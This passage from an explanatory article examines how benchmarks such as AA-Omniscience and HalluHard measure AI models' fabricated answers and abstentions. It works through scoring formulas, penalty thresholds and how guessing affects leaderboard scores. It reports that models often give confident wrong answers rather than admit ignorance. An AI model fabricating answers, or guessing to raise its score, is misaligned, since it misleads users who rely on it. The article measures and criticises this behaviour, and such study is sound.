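At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A score is negative when the share of a model's answers that are right is below the threshold. At a penalty of 9, where the prompt set the threshold at 90%, every model was therefore right on fewer than 90% of the questions it answered. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to keep their scores from falling below zero.

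The experiment used default settings and did not equalise costs, so it is not a fair ranking of the four companies. The article names GPT-5, but *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the published code, lists GPT-5.2, so there is some doubt about which OpenAI model was tested. Three of the four researchers work or have worked for OpenAI, which competes on the tests they want to change.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit: real users rarely state a threshold. A model could follow a stated rubric perfectly and still guess when there is none. Tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use, and with realistic scores they could measure whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be, but someone would first have to decide those scores. The three categories of right, wrong and abstained also leave out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which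 may be what a user wants.

### How AA-Omniscience counts fabrication

The most widely reported current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The tested models answer from memory, without searching the web.

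The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and always abstaining scores 0. This is equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer and deducting 1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

The hallucination rate uses a different denominator. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page defines it as

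wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

so it leaves out every question the model got right. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

A model can lead on accuracy and still fabricate answers to most of the questions it doesn't know. In November 2025, GPT-5 tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 39 correctly and about 49 incorrectly (81% of the remaining 61), and it abstained or answered partly on the other 12. Its index was therefore about −10.

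A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading, because a model can reach zero by refusing to answer anything. The rate therefore means little without the model's accuracy. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on the list, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### How the results changed in a year

When the test came out, only three models had an index above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok, mainly to accuracy. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 44.

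The next table gives results on the original version of the test. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). For Gemini 3 Flash, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported the hallucination rate, and Artificial Analysis reported the accuracy. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, per 100 questions | Abstained or partly right, per 100 |
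|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 12 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 91% | 42 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 7.5 | 42.5 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrong answers fell by about 30 per 100 questions. Right answers rose by 24 and abstentions by only 6, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. GPT-6 Astra still gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on about half the questions it didn't answer correctly.

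Gemini 4 Argon reduced errors mainly by abstaining. Its accuracy was 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Yet Argon and Astra had almost the same index, 42 and 43, because with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, Astra's extra wrong answers nearly cancelled out its extra right ones. With a 3-point penalty, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6.

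Hallucination rates varied widely throughout 2026. In an April listing by Artificial Analysis, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, while GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%. In September, Argon's hallucination rate was 15% and that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 54%, although the two models had nearly the same overall ranking. Models of similar general ability can therefore differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer.

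### The newer version and the 4.2% figure

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Some questions are public and others private. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, the average difference between scores on the two sets was only 0.2 points across 86 models, so there is little sign that models had memorised the public questions.

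Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two Gemini rates were the lowest of any model on the new version. At the time, Google offered both models only to selected users.

The best model depends on how heavily errors are penalized. In the table below, the scores for a 1-point penalty come from Artificial Analysis. The other scores are calculated from the published figures and from Claude's accuracy, derived from its score and hallucination rate.

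| Model | Right / wrong, per 100 questions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 / 17 | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 / 5 | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 / 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Claude leads if errors carry no penalty, Carbon leads at penalties of 1 and 3 points, and Argon leads at 9. The two Gemini models would tie at a penalty of about 4 points. All these scores use the same fixed set of answers. As in the *Nature* experiment, the models might have abstained more if the prompt had included the higher penalties.

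A November news report, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), apparently attributed Argon's rate to Carbon. It described 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. That fits Argon, which had 48% accuracy and a rate that rounds to 4%, but not Carbon, which had a rate of 11%. Voss also wrote that the model hallucinates 4.2% "of the time", but the published rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. Argon answered about 2% of all questions wrongly.

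Even Argon's rate depends heavily on the test. It was 15% on the old version in September and 4% on the new one a month later, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. It is unclear why Argon's rate dropped, so it would be unwise to treat 4% as a fixed property of the model. The figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

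### Abstention in a headline ranking

One prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, now rewards abstention to some extent. The index is a weighted average of nine tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the hallucination rate on the same test makes up 5%, with lower rates scoring higher.

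The effect on guessing is larger than you would expect from the 5%. Suppose a model gets 1,500 of the 3,000 questions right, 750 wrong, and abstains on 750. Its accuracy and hallucination rate are both 50%, and together they contribute 7.50 points to the index. If it guesses on 100 of the abstentions and gets 60 right, accuracy rises to 52%, but the hallucination rate rises to 54.9% and the contribution falls to 7.46. If it gets 70 right, the contribution rises to 7.51. For this model, guessing raises the contribution only if the chance of being right is above about two in three.

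The rest of the index doesn't score this way. A set of hard academic questions, weighted at 10%, counts only right answers, and several other tests count only completed tasks. Still, Artificial Analysis attributed part of Gemini 4 Argon's rise in the ranking to its lower hallucination rate, even though its accuracy on AA-Omniscience had fallen. Google therefore gained from its model's caution on a leaderboard that developers watch, the kind of incentive Kalai and colleagues had asked for.

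### Longer conversations

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA ask short, separate questions. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conversations of several turns, where an early mistake can carry over into later replies. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding. A claim counts as a hallucination if its references are invalid or their content doesn't support it.

Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models in the study, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The questions are deliberately hard, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, so these figures don't describe ordinary use in late 2026. Search cut the rate by up to half, but a model with access to sources can still misreport them. Such errors aren't capability misalignment, because the model no longer lacks the information.

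The rate also varied with the model's size and ability, the amount of reasoning, the subject and the position in the conversation. A single hallucination rate for a model therefore doesn't show this variation, and the *HalluHard* figures aren't directly comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, which measure something else.

### What developers disclose

Companies publish some results on fabrication, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA figures and Anthropic's net score, but reports on new models also cover many other risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on model training, as well as long assessments of chemical, biological and cyber misuse. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists topics from Anthropic's latest report, including biological threats, cyber security and the safety of agents.

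Much less is publicly known about how companies cut fabrication. Kalai and colleagues, for example, don't explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini to abstain so often. It is also unclear how Google achieved Argon's low hallucination rate. Google could have removed unfamiliar facts from the fine-tuning data, rewarded abstention in reinforcement learning, or withheld answers with low confidence. It could also have run something like the consistency check on each reply, which would leave the underlying model as prone to guessing as before.

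An outside test can't distinguish between these explanations, since all of them would produce more abstentions. Researchers have shown with small open models which kinds of training increase or reduce fabrication, and Artificial Analysis has shown that some very large models fabricate much less than others. But without details of how the large models were trained, nobody outside the companies can check whether the same methods account for the difference.

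### Do users want "I don't know"?

A common objection to all these proposals is that people may prefer a chatbot that always answers. If so, a company that trains its model to abstain will lose customers to one that doesn't, whatever the leaderboards reward. Argon abstained or answered only partly on about half the questions in the new AA-Omniscience test, and few people would keep using a product that did so that often.

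The tests exaggerate how often models fabricate, because they use questions chosen to be hard for models. Most of what people ask a chatbot is easier, or has no single right answer. A model that abstains can also still get the user an answer, though more slowly, if it has a search tool. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit systems with such tools, because a model that can detect when it lacks a fact can pass the question to the search tool.

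The evidence on preferences partly supports the objection. The raters studied by Zhou and colleagues had a mild bias against hedged texts, which preference training can amplify. But in a separate experiment by the same researchers, people usually chose to look an answer up when the chatbot expressed doubt, as a careful developer would hope.

Neither result shows whether people would stop using a chatbot that admits ignorance. Raters judge an answer when they read it, often without knowing whether it is true, while a customer may find out later that a confident answer was wrong. A fair test would let people use a cautious and a confident chatbot for several weeks, show them which answers were wrong, and then ask them to choose.

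Where errors are expensive, the opposite commercial argument may apply. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, and that one court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000. Voss also reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. Voss's mistake about Gemini is a reason to treat these details with care. Still, a law firm facing such penalties has an obvious reason to prefer a model like Argon, while someone looking for quiz answers might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 5.5.

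Improving models' knowledge will reduce this conflict but not end it. Kalai and colleagues note that some questions have no available answer, however large the model or thorough its search. On those questions, a company has to choose between a model that answers "I don't know" and one that makes up an answer.
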